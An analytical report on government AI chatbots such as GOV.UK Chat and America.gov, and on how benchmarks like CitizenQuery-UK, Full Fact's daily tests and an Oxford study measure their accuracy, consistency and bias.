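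A tester can show that an answer contradicts the law with one question and a copy of the law. To find random variation, the tester repeats the question in the same words within a short time. An operator can reduce this variation by having the software always choose the most probable word, or by storing an approved answer to each common question. Neither method makes the answer correct, as the scripted tax tool shows.

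A silent change is much harder to prove, because random variation can look the same. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain question one time in five, at random. If two people each ask once, there is a 32% chance that one gets an answer and the other a refusal, even though the system has not changed. A few screenshots from different days are therefore weak evidence. But if ten people got answers on Tuesday and ten got refusals on Wednesday, chance would be a very poor explanation, because even a chatbot that randomly refused half the time would produce that sequence less than once in a million tries.

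But this calculation assumes that each reply is generated separately, and America.gov stores answers and reuses them. If the chatbot refused once by chance and the site stored the refusal, everyone who asked the same question over the next two hours might see it, so ten refusals could be copies of one.

### Why a version history matters

The tester also needs enough replies from before the change. Nobody had a long record of America.gov's replies, because the refusals began on its first day. For an older system, somebody would have to ask the same questions regularly, as researchers have done with some commercial chatbots, and guess in advance which ones would matter. If the operator changed how the system answers a rarely asked question, such as one about fees for an unusual permit, probably nobody would have a record of the old answers.

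MyCity shows that changes are much easier to detect in fixed text than in generated answers. The Markup could document the city's unannounced edits to the disclaimer by comparing screenshots of the old and new pages. The chatbot's answers about withholding rent changed in the same week, but the reporters could not tell whether the city had done anything to change them, because the chatbot could give many different answers on the same afternoon.

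The Administrative Conference asked agencies in 2022 to keep a public archive of changes to their scripted answers. A generative system has no complete list of answers to archive, but its operator could publish a dated entry whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the filters or the source pages. The entries should also cover suppliers' updates, because a new version of Gemini or Grok could alter answers without anyone at GSA intending it. Researchers would then know which dates to compare, though they would still have to test whether the answers had changed. Because publishing the instructions themselves might help people get round legitimate safeguards, an entry could give the date and purpose of a change ("no longer answers questions about past elections") without the exact wording.

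Users also need to hear about improvements. If New York corrected MyCity's answer on cash, a shopkeeper who had read the old answer would not have learned of the correction without asking again. Under current plans, people will be able to complete forms and applications on America.gov by early 2027. Someone who fills in a form based on one answer and later gets a different one will want to know whether the law changed, the system changed or the first answer was wrong.

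## GOV.UK Chat in Britain: how a national assistant is built and checked

Outsiders know far more about how GOV.UK Chat works than about how MyCity or America.gov works, because the Government Digital Service (GDS) has published the assistant's design, some of its code and the results of two large pilots.

### From prototype to app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It worked from whole web pages and couldn't answer some questions because the page was too long. Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful, but GDS concluded that they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. The prototype sometimes made things up, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate.

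Two public pilots followed. The first, for businesses, ran in late 2024. It used OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, and 30 GOV.UK pages on business support linked to it, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. GDS later switched to Anthropic's Claude and ran the second pilot inside the GOV.UK phone app in October 2025.

GDS opened the chatbot to everyone with the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users, Trendall reported that week in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). Most of the later changes GDS has described concern presentation. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, explained how designers had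 combined three introductory messages into one to suit small screens.

### One question, step by step

In May 2026 LITRG asked the chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back "my heating payment". GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the chatbot handles such questions.

Before anyone asks a question, GDS filters GOV.UK's roughly 700,000 pages to remove unsuitable content and the types of document likely to contain personal data. The remaining 80,000 to 100,000 pages are split into about 700,000 chunks. Each chunk keeps the headings above it, so a sentence about income over £35,000 stays attached to the title "Winter Fuel Payment". LITRG noted in July that the sources do not include HMRC's staff manuals. A manual lists the exemption for people on the five exempt benefits, but the main guide omits it, so the chatbot cannot tell them about it unless another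 guidance page mentions it.

When the question arrives, a filter rejects it if it contains an email address, phone number or card number. A language model then checks for "jailbreaking", an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate answer. Next, the model chooses from a fixed set of strategies. It may return a greeting, ask the user to clarify, redirect a request for advice, or look for an answer in the guidance. LITRG's question could count as a request for advice, since it asks how a rule applies to one person, but the system answered it, so it evidently treated the question as a request for information.

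The search should then match "heating payment" to the Winter Fuel Payment. A second step reorders the results using weights that GDS staff set for each document type, which should put a current guide above an old announcement. Claude then receives the top-ranked chunks, with instructions to reason in steps, rely only on GOV.UK guidance and cite the pages it uses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, Claude should give a partial answer.

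Finally, another call to a language model checks the finished answer against numbered rules. A result of "True | 3, 4" means the answer broke rules 3 and 4, according to the developer page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. GDS considered checking each rule separately, which would have been more transparent. It chose a single combined check because this was faster and cheaper and had tested well, as the decision record *Output guardrails* (2024) shows.

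The rules exclude personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, among other things. The Government Digital Service (GDS) transparency record adds a filter for advice, tone and "quality", but doesn't define quality. None of the published rules requires comparing each statement with the page it cites. The checks on questions and answers stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). But a wrong answer to an honest question could pass every check if its tone were calm and neutral. The user would then have to find the mistake by opening the links under the answer.

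### What GDS tests for

GDS judges each new version by six criteria. Three concern faithfulness and one concerns consistency:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer follows the retrieved pages | Faithfulness: adds nothing |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | Faithfulness: misstates nothing |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | Faithfulness: drops nothing that matters |
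| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Consistency |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Whether people get a usable answer |
| Reputational safety | The system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | Mainly harm to the government's reputation |

An answer can be grounded but wrong, for example if it is copied from an outdated page. All three tests of faithfulness use GOV.UK as the standard, so they can miss gaps in the official guides.

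The answer rate also matters for consistency. In the first pilot, GDS found that some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. Someone in the same circumstances who wrote more clearly might have got one. GDS responded by having the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

Some of the testing relies on LLM judges, language models instructed to grade another model's output. A contributor to the public code, chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, sets out how one of the scores works. The judge lists the facts in the retrieved pages and the claims in the answer. It marks each claim "yes" if the facts support it, "no" if they contradict it, and "idk" (I don't know) if they do neither. The score is the share of claims that did not get a "no":

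score = 1 − (contradicted claims ÷ all claims)

An answer with ten claims scores 0.9 even if the official pages support only six, contradict one and don't mention the other three. In a more extreme example that chaecramb posted with the code, the judge had received no official text, apparently because of a bug that another developer found later. It marked every claim about applying for a passport "idk", and the answer got a perfect score of 1.0.

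An answer that left out the £35,000 test could also score 1.0, because the formula counts only the claims an answer makes. GDS has other measures for omissions, such as factual recall, which is the share of the facts in an ideal answer that also appear in the real one. Nothing published connects the faithfulness score with the accuracy figure that GDS gives the public, so a minister who quoted that figure as evidence of faithfulness would be claiming too much.

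### What 90% accuracy means

Across the two pilots, 10,777 users asked about 26,500 questions. GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, which it credits to its data scientists and to better models. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers, but GDS was unwilling to give up accuracy for speed.

Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers counted as inaccurate covered only part of the question. GDS does not say whether the 90% accuracy figure includes questions that got no answer. If it doesn't, out of 100 questions within the chatbot's scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

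Assessors scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs in the first pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the second, both reasonably large samples. The satisfaction survey was much smaller. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful, but this is based on 45 responses, so the figure represents about 33 people.

The published methods do not include asking the same question several times, or asking it for two people who have the same circumstances but write differently. The public testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, typically compares each answer with an expected one. This measures accuracy question by question, and the average can hide large differences between people. For example, if a fifth of users write in halting English and get accurate answers 70% of the time, while everyone else gets them 95% of the time, the average is 90%.

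Testing each question more than once matters too, because a chatbot that always gets one question in ten wrong has the same accuracy as one that gets every question wrong a tenth of the time. GDS could fix the first by finding the bad answers, but a tester who asked each question once would miss most of the second chatbot's errors. A user's earlier messages can also affect the answer. *About GOV.UK Chat* advises people to clear their chats before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate, so two people who type identical words may get answers of different quality.

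In the seven weeks before the launch, the chatbot handled about 300 questions a day. At 90% accuracy, about 30 of its answers each day would have been inaccurate. The government wants it to handle many more questions. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and officials think the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries, Trendall reports. At one question per call and the same accuracy, that would mean up to about 5,000 inaccurate answers a day.

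The harm a failed answer would do depends on what is wrong with it. An answer that omits a helpline's opening hours counts as one failure, and so does an answer that wrongly tells someone they owe no tax. The consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory makes this objection to the 90% figure in *AI is exposing the organisation* (2026), and recounts a test that The Times reported at the launch. Someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. In fact, parents lose eligibility once they expect an adjusted net income (roughly, taxable income after certain deductions) of more than £100,000.

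The chatbot's conclusion may have been right, since an income of exactly £100,000 is not over the limit. But a parent who believed the explanation would not realise that earning one more pound would put them over it. The tax expert Dan Neidle also told The Times about misleading answers on capital gains tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

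Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, defended the chatbot as "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's published comparison is with consumer AI assistants, which it says score lower on questions about government. CitizenQuery, a benchmark built from GOV.UK pages, tests such assistants. Comparing the chatbot with helpline staff would be harder because, although they make mistakes, they can also ask a caller about other income or pass a difficult case to a colleague.

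### Three questions about tax

LITRG tested the chatbot on common tax questions in May 2026 and published three of the results in detail. The first answer was good. LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, and the chatbot correctly gave HMRC's £10,000 threshold for savings income. It added that other circumstances might still require a return and explained how HMRC collects the tax from people who don't file one.

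The second answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot said it would not. For this tax, a gift generally counts as a sale at market value. Someone who buys a rental house for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 has made a gain of £100,000 and may owe tax on it, although they received no money. Gifts between spouses usually are not taxed, so the chatbot may have wrongly applied the rule for spouses to a sister.

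The third was the winter fuel question, which Chat answered by first saying, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Further down, the reply suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG credited it for this but worried that people would read only the first line.

Even people who read on to the caveat may be misled. The woman with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 of savings interest thinks of only the pension as her income, and the chatbot has told her on that basis that she can keep the money. When she then reads that she should check whether her income is over £35,000, she will probably compare that with £33,000 and feel reassured, unless she already knows that the interest counts.

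Order can matter even when the caveat is complete. Compare "No, you keep the payment. This assumes that the pension is your only taxable income" with "If the pension is your only taxable income, you keep the payment." The condition is the same, but in the first version she reads the answer before she learns that it depends on anything. Cauble's American readers had a similar problem with exceptions that came after the main answer. A checker who splits both versions into separate commitments may well score them as equal, because C(A) is an unordered set. Checking the order requires a further rule, for instance that no "yes" or "no" may come before a condition that could reverse it.

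To reduce the wait, GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. This could make the problem worse, because more people may stop reading early if the first words they see are "No, you do not". Users liked the change in tests, but the present safety checks need a finished answer, so GDS would have to redesign them.

The answers to LITRG's questions suggested accuracy below 90%, but LITRG gave no percentage and noted that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. GDS can also change the model at any time, so the same questions might get better answers now.

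### Information or advice

GDS states that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". Information usually means setting out a rule, while advice means applying it to one person or recommending what to do. "HMRC takes the payment back if your total income is over £35,000" is information. "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" looks like advice because it is a conclusion about one person's case, yet it got past both the routing step and the final filter.

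Most readers probably wouldn't notice the line, and the government's own descriptions blur it. In the transparency record, it promises "quick, personalised answers", and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, introduced the chatbot as a way for a parent to find out "what childcare you're entitled to" and get "a straight answer". The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, also lists official calculators for childcare, Stamp Duty and maternity pay, which would often be a safer way to settle a personal question.

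Early user research gives another reason for doubt. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some people trusted the GOV.UK name too much and thought they would spot any errors themselves. GDS tried several kinds of warning before settling on timed messages that explained how such systems can state false information confidently. After that, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, a large improvement, but about one in five still did not. The figure also does not measure whether participants understood the difference between information and advice, and a user who knows that the chatbot makes mistakes can still believe that it has considered her case.

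The terms of use in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) state, "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." Whether HMRC could be held to a wrong answer is a separate legal question. The same terms forbid users to enter personal data, while LITRG advises them to give as much information as possible because the quality of the answer depends on it. The automatic filter looks for details such as phone numbers, so an income figure will get through. But a cautious pensioner may well leave out her savings interest because she has agreed not to share personal data.

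She may also find it hard to prove what the chatbot told her. Clearing a chat, which GDS recommends for accuracy, deletes her copy of the answers. GDS stores questions and answers for 12 months, but LITRG sensibly tells people to take screenshots.

### Plans for an assistant that acts

GDS wants GOV.UK Chat to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes early work on simple transactions, inspired by Ukraine's government assistant Diia.AI, and on versions inside departments' own services.

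These versions would need to know more about the user. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* describes a review of 200 real questions and answers from a system connected to GOV.UK content. The review found that the system could misread what the person needed if it answered immediately, and one proposed remedy was to ask clarifying questions first. For the winter fuel question, "Do you have any other taxable income?" would probably have been enough.

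In some prototypes, the system collects such facts with buttons instead of free text. Newton-Dunn's *Principles for using conversational and deterministic UI* shows one that asks about employment status and another with an account page where users can check and correct their saved employment and marital status. This would make it much easier to tailor the content of an answer, because the system would no longer have to guess the facts from a chatty message. But buttons have the same weakness as the American tax tool, whose users could not mention facts that the options left out. Saved facts also go out of date. A woman who separates from her husband and forgets to update her account could get wrong answers about benefits for months, even if everything she types is true.

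It would be hard to describe an assistant that knows a pensioner's marital status and fills in her forms as offering only general information. Mistakes would also be harder to catch. Today, a pensioner who reads a wrong answer still has to act on it herself, and might check the guidance first. If the assistant misjudged her income and opted her out of the winter fuel payment, she might not find out until the money failed to arrive.

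GDS is also working on ways to hand users over to departments' support staff. Some people in the pilots asked to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot cannot see.

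## CitizenQuery-UK: scoring answers against official text

GDS's accuracy figure covers only its own chatbot, but people also ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about tax and benefits. CitizenQuery-UK is a public set of questions and reference answers for testing how accurately such systems explain British government rules. A team from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a research organisation in London, built it with colleagues at NASA and several universities and released it in February 2026.

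### How the team built the questions

Majithia and colleagues copied the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. They gave each page to Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked it to invent people who might need the page. The model chose each person's age group, education, digital literacy, occupation, household income and part of the United Kingdom. It then wrote a question they might ask and a short answer for them, using only the page's text. After removing faulty entries, the team had 22,066 question-and-answer pairs, about eight per page.

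To keep the questions from sounding artificial, the team modelled them on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. The invented people don't always suit their questions. In one published example, a girl under 18 asks about an employer who owes a worker a tax refund and can't afford to pay it.

The instructions also called for questions about "definite information only", with no "may" or "might". This makes the answers easier to mark but excludes questions with no settled answer, like the one about the MBA.

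### From an answer to a score

The team tests a model by sending it a question and the asker's profile. A small classifier then flags refusals, which receive no score. A response that gives information and adds a warning still counts as an answer.

Next, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. For example, "HMRC takes back the whole payment through your tax code" contains two claims, one about the amount and one about the method. The model has already split the reference answer into facts in the same way. Finally, it acts as an LLM judge and applies a form of entailment test, marking each claim as supported if it follows from the reference answer.

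Suppose the reference answer contains K facts, and the model's answer contains N claims, of which the judge accepts S. The team calculates four numbers:

- precision = S ÷ N
- recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- excess claims = N − K

Precision falls when an answer contains unsupported claims, and recall falls when it has too few supported ones. F1@K, the main score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so perfect precision can't make up for very poor recall.

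For example, a reference answer on winter fuel payments might contain five facts: HMRC takes the payment back if a person's total income is over £35,000, it takes back the whole payment, it collects the money through the tax code or tax return, a partner's income does not count, and people can opt out of the payment. Answer A gives all of these facts except how HMRC collects the money. It adds that people on certain benefits are exempt, that ISA interest does not count, that people in Scotland opt out through a different agency, and that the charge began with the winter 2025 payments. Answer B makes five claims: HMRC takes the payment back from people with incomes above £35,000, people with lower incomes keep it, HMRC takes back all of it, nobody above £35,000 keeps any of it, and HMRC collects the money through the tax code or tax return.

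| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (N) | 8 | 5 |
| Supported claims (S) | 4 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall at K | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1@K | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Excess claims | 3 | 0 |

Most pensioners would be better off with answer A. Its four extra claims are true, but they halve its precision because the reference answer does not contain them. Answer B gets full marks without mentioning partners or opting out, because the formula counts every supported claim, even when several state the same fact. The team chose F1@K partly so that a model could not raise its score by repeating one correct fact, but the cap on recall only prevents this once S has reached K. The problem is probably smaller in practice than in this example, since human checkers found that claims within a list rarely overlapped.

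The team could have checked answers against the whole GOV.UK page, which would have rewarded some of answer A's extra claims. It decided against this because a page sets out conditions for many readers, and the judge would have had to work out which applied to the person asking. The benchmark still depends on a model doing this tailoring correctly, because Qwen has to do it earlier, when it writes the reference answer.

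### What the eleven models scored

The team tested eleven models on 7,355 questions each, except for the four ChatGPT models, which answered only 500 because of limits on access. Each model answered the questions once without examples and once after seeing three sample questions with answers. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median | Standard deviation | Excess claims | Mean with examples | Excess claims with examples |
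|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.86 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.86 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 | 0.78 | 15.1 |
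| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 7.5 |

Newer models have replaced all eleven. The scores also can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because GDS judges whole answers as accurate or not and its chatbot retrieves official pages first. These models apparently answered from what they learned in training, since the team lists tests with web search as future work.

The spread of scores matters more than the averages. ChatGPT 5.2 has a higher median than Claude but a lower mean, so its typical answer is better, but its bad answers are worse or more common. Its figures are consistent with about one answer in seven scoring zero and the rest scoring about 0.95. A department choosing between the two might reasonably prefer Claude, because a benefit claimant who gets a bad answer isn't helped by the good answers other people get.

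The Open Data Institute published some of the wrong answers. Guardian's Allowance goes to people bringing up a child whose parents have died, but GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered that claimants qualify only if they are the guardian of a child who has died. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order, which could have sent a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3 32B gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it files and when.

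A good adviser would have asked the charity that question first. But the benchmark allows only one reply, and a question contains no claims that the reference answer could support. GOV.UK Chat would therefore lose marks for its clarifying questions.

Without examples, ten of the eleven models refused fewer than 1% of questions, and even that may be too high because the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.67% of valid answers as refusals. Eight models had refusal rates below this, so all of their recorded refusals could be false alarms. The Open Data Institute argues on its report page that models should admit ignorance more often, because no advice is better than bad advice. That seems right for someone deciding whether to go to court, but every question in the set had an answer on GOV.UK, so a refusal would have reflected a gap in the model's knowledge, not in the rules.

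### Do shorter answers get worse?

Claude's answers contained almost 17 more claims than the reference answers. The longest answers included tables and repeated or loosely related information, which makes it harder for readers to find the condition that applies to them. An obvious remedy is to show the model examples of short answers first.

In the paper's results, six of the eleven models gave shorter answers after seeing examples, and five of those six scored lower. The other five gave longer answers, and four of them scored higher. The Open Data Institute's press summary describes only the first pattern, saying that models given examples "spoke less and became less accurate". The report page is closer to the results, saying only that models "sometimes" get more wrong when they say less. The paper's discussion mistakenly names ChatGPT 5.2 as the one model that wrote more and scored lower,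 but the results show that it was o3.

Most of the changes were small. Claude's mean fell by 0.01 and Llama 3.3 70B's by less. ChatGPT 5.2's rose by 0.01, which is within the variation expected by chance for 500 answers with scores this widely spread. The means for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B each fell by 0.04 to 0.05, and Kimi's rose by about as much.

The scores also do not establish the ODI's explanation that models asked for shorter answers use material from elsewhere on the web instead of official guidance. An unsupported claim is one that does not follow from a particular reference answer. It may come from a blog or a different GOV.UK page, or the model may have made it up. Someone would have to trace each claim to find out which. The experiment did not isolate the effect of length either, because the examples also changed the style and content of the answers. A cleaner test would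 give each model the same question with two different word limits.

### How far to trust the scores

The method depends on the reference answers, which Majithia and colleagues assume represent the official text perfectly. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs twice, fewer than one in 200 of the total, and the team adjusted its instructions in response, but errors remain. In the example about the employer, the reference answer says a refund typically takes three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" for people who provide their bank details. This makes little sense, because ten days is less than three weeks. The official page presumably offers faster payment to people who give bank details. If so, the reference answer contains semantic drift, and a model that stated the rule clearly could lose marks for it.

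The judge is a weak point too. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even when the team ran the tests, and it was also one of the eleven models being scored. It came third, ahead of every ChatGPT model. The team warns that a model may favour its own answers, though researchers disagree about how common this is. The ODI concluded that small, cheap models often do as well as large commercial ones. Qwen3 32B's results are better evidence for this than Llama's, because Llama scored its own answers.

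Claude's score raises a different doubt about the judge. A mean F1@K of 0.87 requires an average precision of at least 0.77, even if recall is always perfect. If a typical reference answer had ten facts, Claude's answer would have about 27 claims, and the judge would have accepted about 21 of them. Ten facts can't easily support 21 separate claims. Claude may have repeated itself, or the judge may have accepted claims that were plausible but missing from the reference. So the judge was probably much less strict about extra claims than the rule that would take so many marks from answer A. Human checkers' judgments agreed well with the scores, but they looked at only 100 outputs from the various stages of the process.

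Scoring errors also occur when rules change after the answer key is written. The £35,000 test for winter fuel payments did not exist before the winter of 2025, so an answer key from a year earlier would mark the current rule as wrong and the old one as right. A model with more recent training data could then score lower than an outdated one. The team acknowledges that the reference answers began to go out of date almost as soon as it released them, and is developing a way to update them regularly.

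The benchmark is still useful. An answer that invents a court order will usually lose marks under any sensible answer key, and large score differences between models probably reflect real differences in knowledge. But a gap of 0.02 is too small to justify choosing one model over another.

### Different askers with different questions

CitizenQuery-UK does not test whether a model treats everyone the same, because each of its invented askers has a different question. Suppose a model averaged 0.85 for people with high digital literacy and 0.78 for those with low. The model might be giving the second group worse answers, or Qwen might have given that group harder questions, for instance about disability benefits instead of driving tests.

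The rule, the facts and the style in A(r, x, s) all change from one asker to the next, so any of them could cause a difference in scores. Measuring consistency requires matched pairs, in which two people ask the same question under the same rule and differ in one respect that doesn't matter under the rule.

The existing dataset would make this fairly easy, because the asker's profile is separate from the question. A tester could resend all 7,355 questions, changing only "low" digital literacy to "high", then compare the commitments in each pair of answers. Household income and location would not suit this test, because changing either may rightly change the answer. Income often decides who qualifies for a benefit, and the rules differ between England and Scotland.

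The tester would also have to send each version several times. The team ran every model at a temperature of zero, at which a model always chooses the most probable word. This helps others reproduce the results but hides most of the random variation that users see. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that this variation persists in current models. The leading model scored 92.4% on a new Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

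### Full Fact's daily questions

Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The charity's report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People marked the replies, which avoids the problem of a weak judge but limits how many questions the charity can cover.

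One of Full Fact's five criteria is consistency, which requires a chatbot to give "materially the same answer" when someone repeats a question later or phrases it differently. The word "materially" allows harmless differences in the answer's wording. The definition does not mention who is asking, so a chatbot could meet it and still give worse answers to people who seem foreign.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented old figures or policies as current, which can cost people money when an entitlement has changed.

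Asking each chatbot the same questions every day for ten weeks should produce about 70 replies per question from each one. Nobody had such a record for America.gov, and having one makes it much easier to tell an unannounced change from random variation.

Technology companies objected to this kind of testing after an earlier Full Fact trial on false claims. OpenAI complained that tests through its developer interface did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google said that the charity had used outdated Gemini models, and that Google's website debunked the same claims when the company tried them again. The ODI's team also used developer interfaces. The objection is fair if the aim is to test what the public sees in an app, but it matters less for a government department, which would normally build its own chatbot through such an interface.

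### One nation's rule for everyone

Several chatbots also presented one nation's rule as if it applied across the whole UK when the law differs between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Qwen3 32B made a similar error in the ODI's test when it told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

The causes may differ. CitizenQuery-UK gives the model the asker's region, which the model can fail to use, but people who type a question into a chatbot often don't mention where they live. As with the pensioner's savings interest, the chatbot then has to ask, or include the condition in its answer ("in England, you can claim if...").

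An average accuracy score can hide this mistake. Only about 15% of people in the United Kingdom live outside England, so a chatbot that always gave the English rule would be right for the other 85%. Repeating the question would not expose the mistake either, because the chatbot might give the same answer every day for ten weeks. The error breaches the second condition on A(r, x, s), because the answer stays the same where the law differs. To find it, a tester has to ask the same question once for someone in Leeds and once for someone in Glasgow, and know that the two answers should differ.

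## Does the answer change with who seems to be asking

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), researchers at the University of Oxford, ran a matched test of the kind CitizenQuery-UK lacks. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, they kept each question the same and changed only who seemed to be asking. One of their five sets of questions was about eligibility for American government benefits.

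### The Oxford experiment

The researchers wanted text from real people, so they used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants also reported personal details, including their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education. Some talked about whatever they liked, and others followed an instruction to discuss their values or a controversial subject.

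Kearney and colleagues placed each conversation before each test question, as though the same person had carried on typing, and left the question unchanged. The 100 benefits questions cover 50 programmes, each with one question where the person qualifies and one where they don't. In one, a member of an American Indian tribe who has limited income and resources asks about a form of financial assistance. Every question should contain all the facts the model needs. The rule r and the facts x are therefore the same whichever conversation comes first, so the answer should be too.

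The team tested Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which were told to answer only "Yes" or "No". For these questions, the team recorded the probability each model gave to each word, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for both. For example, probabilities of 0.72 for "Yes" and 0.26 for "No" give 0.72 divided by 0.98, or 73%. This figure shows small shifts that a single answer would hide.

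The team then calculated two scores. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a group's probabilities differ significantly from those of a reference group, such as women's from men's. Bias measures whether the differences go in one direction across all the questions on a subject. Suppose that, out of 100 benefits questions, a model gave "eligible" a higher probability for women than for men on 30 and a lower probability, by the same amount, on another 30. Its sensitivity would be 60% and its bias zero. Women would not lose out on average, but a woman and a man with the same facts could still get different answers.

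Both models were sensitive to gender and ethnicity on every subject. On some subjects, the answers to more than half the questions differed between women and men, or between Black and White people. Answers differed between non-binary people and men on roughly 10% to 20% of questions. Qwen3 was much more sensitive than Llama 3 on benefits.

In both models, women and non-binary people were less likely than men to be told they were eligible for benefits. For legal questions, such as whether workers can stop an employer tracking their phones, the team counted an answer as favourable if it gave the asker a right against the other side. Llama 3 tended to favour women and non-binary people over men. Qwen3 tended to favour Black people over White people, and White people over people of mixed ethnicity. Across all the groups, those that did better with one model on legal questions tended to do worse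 with the other (a correlation of −0.52). A department that switched models might only change who got the less favourable answers.

Women's lower chance of being told they are eligible doesn't necessarily mean they got worse answers. In half of the benefits questions, the person doesn't qualify, and a woman who is correctly told so is better off than a man who is wrongly told he qualifies. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent but not whether they were accurate, although their answer key for the benefits questions would have let them check whether women got more wrong answers.

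### How much the differences matter

The threshold for a significant difference was p < 0.05, so chance alone should make about 5 questions in 100 look sensitive to any given group. A score of 50% is far above that, but up to half of a 10% score could be noise. The results for different questions also aren't independent, because the same conversations precede all of them. If the women in the sample happened to discuss something that pushes a model towards "No", many questions would shift together, and the count could rise well above five without gender having any effect.

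The legal scores probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. For each legal question, the researchers picked the American city for which the model's answer was least certain, and uncertain answers are easier to change. They did not select the benefits questions this way.

A shift in probability often leaves the answer unchanged. With about 800,000 benefits results from each model, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues measured bias in log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and the differences they found on benefits are in the hundredths. A gap of 0.05 would lower a 50% chance of "Yes" to about 48.8%, and a 90% chance to about 89.5%. If the software always picks the likelier word, the person with the 89.5% chance still gets a "Yes". If it picks at random according to the probabilities, about one such person in 200 gets a different answer. The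 effect on any one person is small, but a gap of one percentage point among 100,000 women would change the answer for 1,000 of them.

The earlier conversation is the weakest part of the design. Few people argue with a chatbot about religion and then ask it about a benefit. The conversations differ in topic as well as style, and the team kept those in which people said outright who they were, so the experiment can't show that the way people talk caused the differences. Some questions are also vaguer than the design intends. For example, "limited income" doesn't specify an amount, so a model might fill the gap with whatever the person mentioned earlier. The setup is still somewhat realistic, since GOV.UK Chat also uses earlier messages as context.

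### Repeating the test on other models

Newer models have replaced Llama 3 and Qwen3 32B. Three teams have since reused the Oxford questions on other models, some of them newer, and their results support only part of the original finding.

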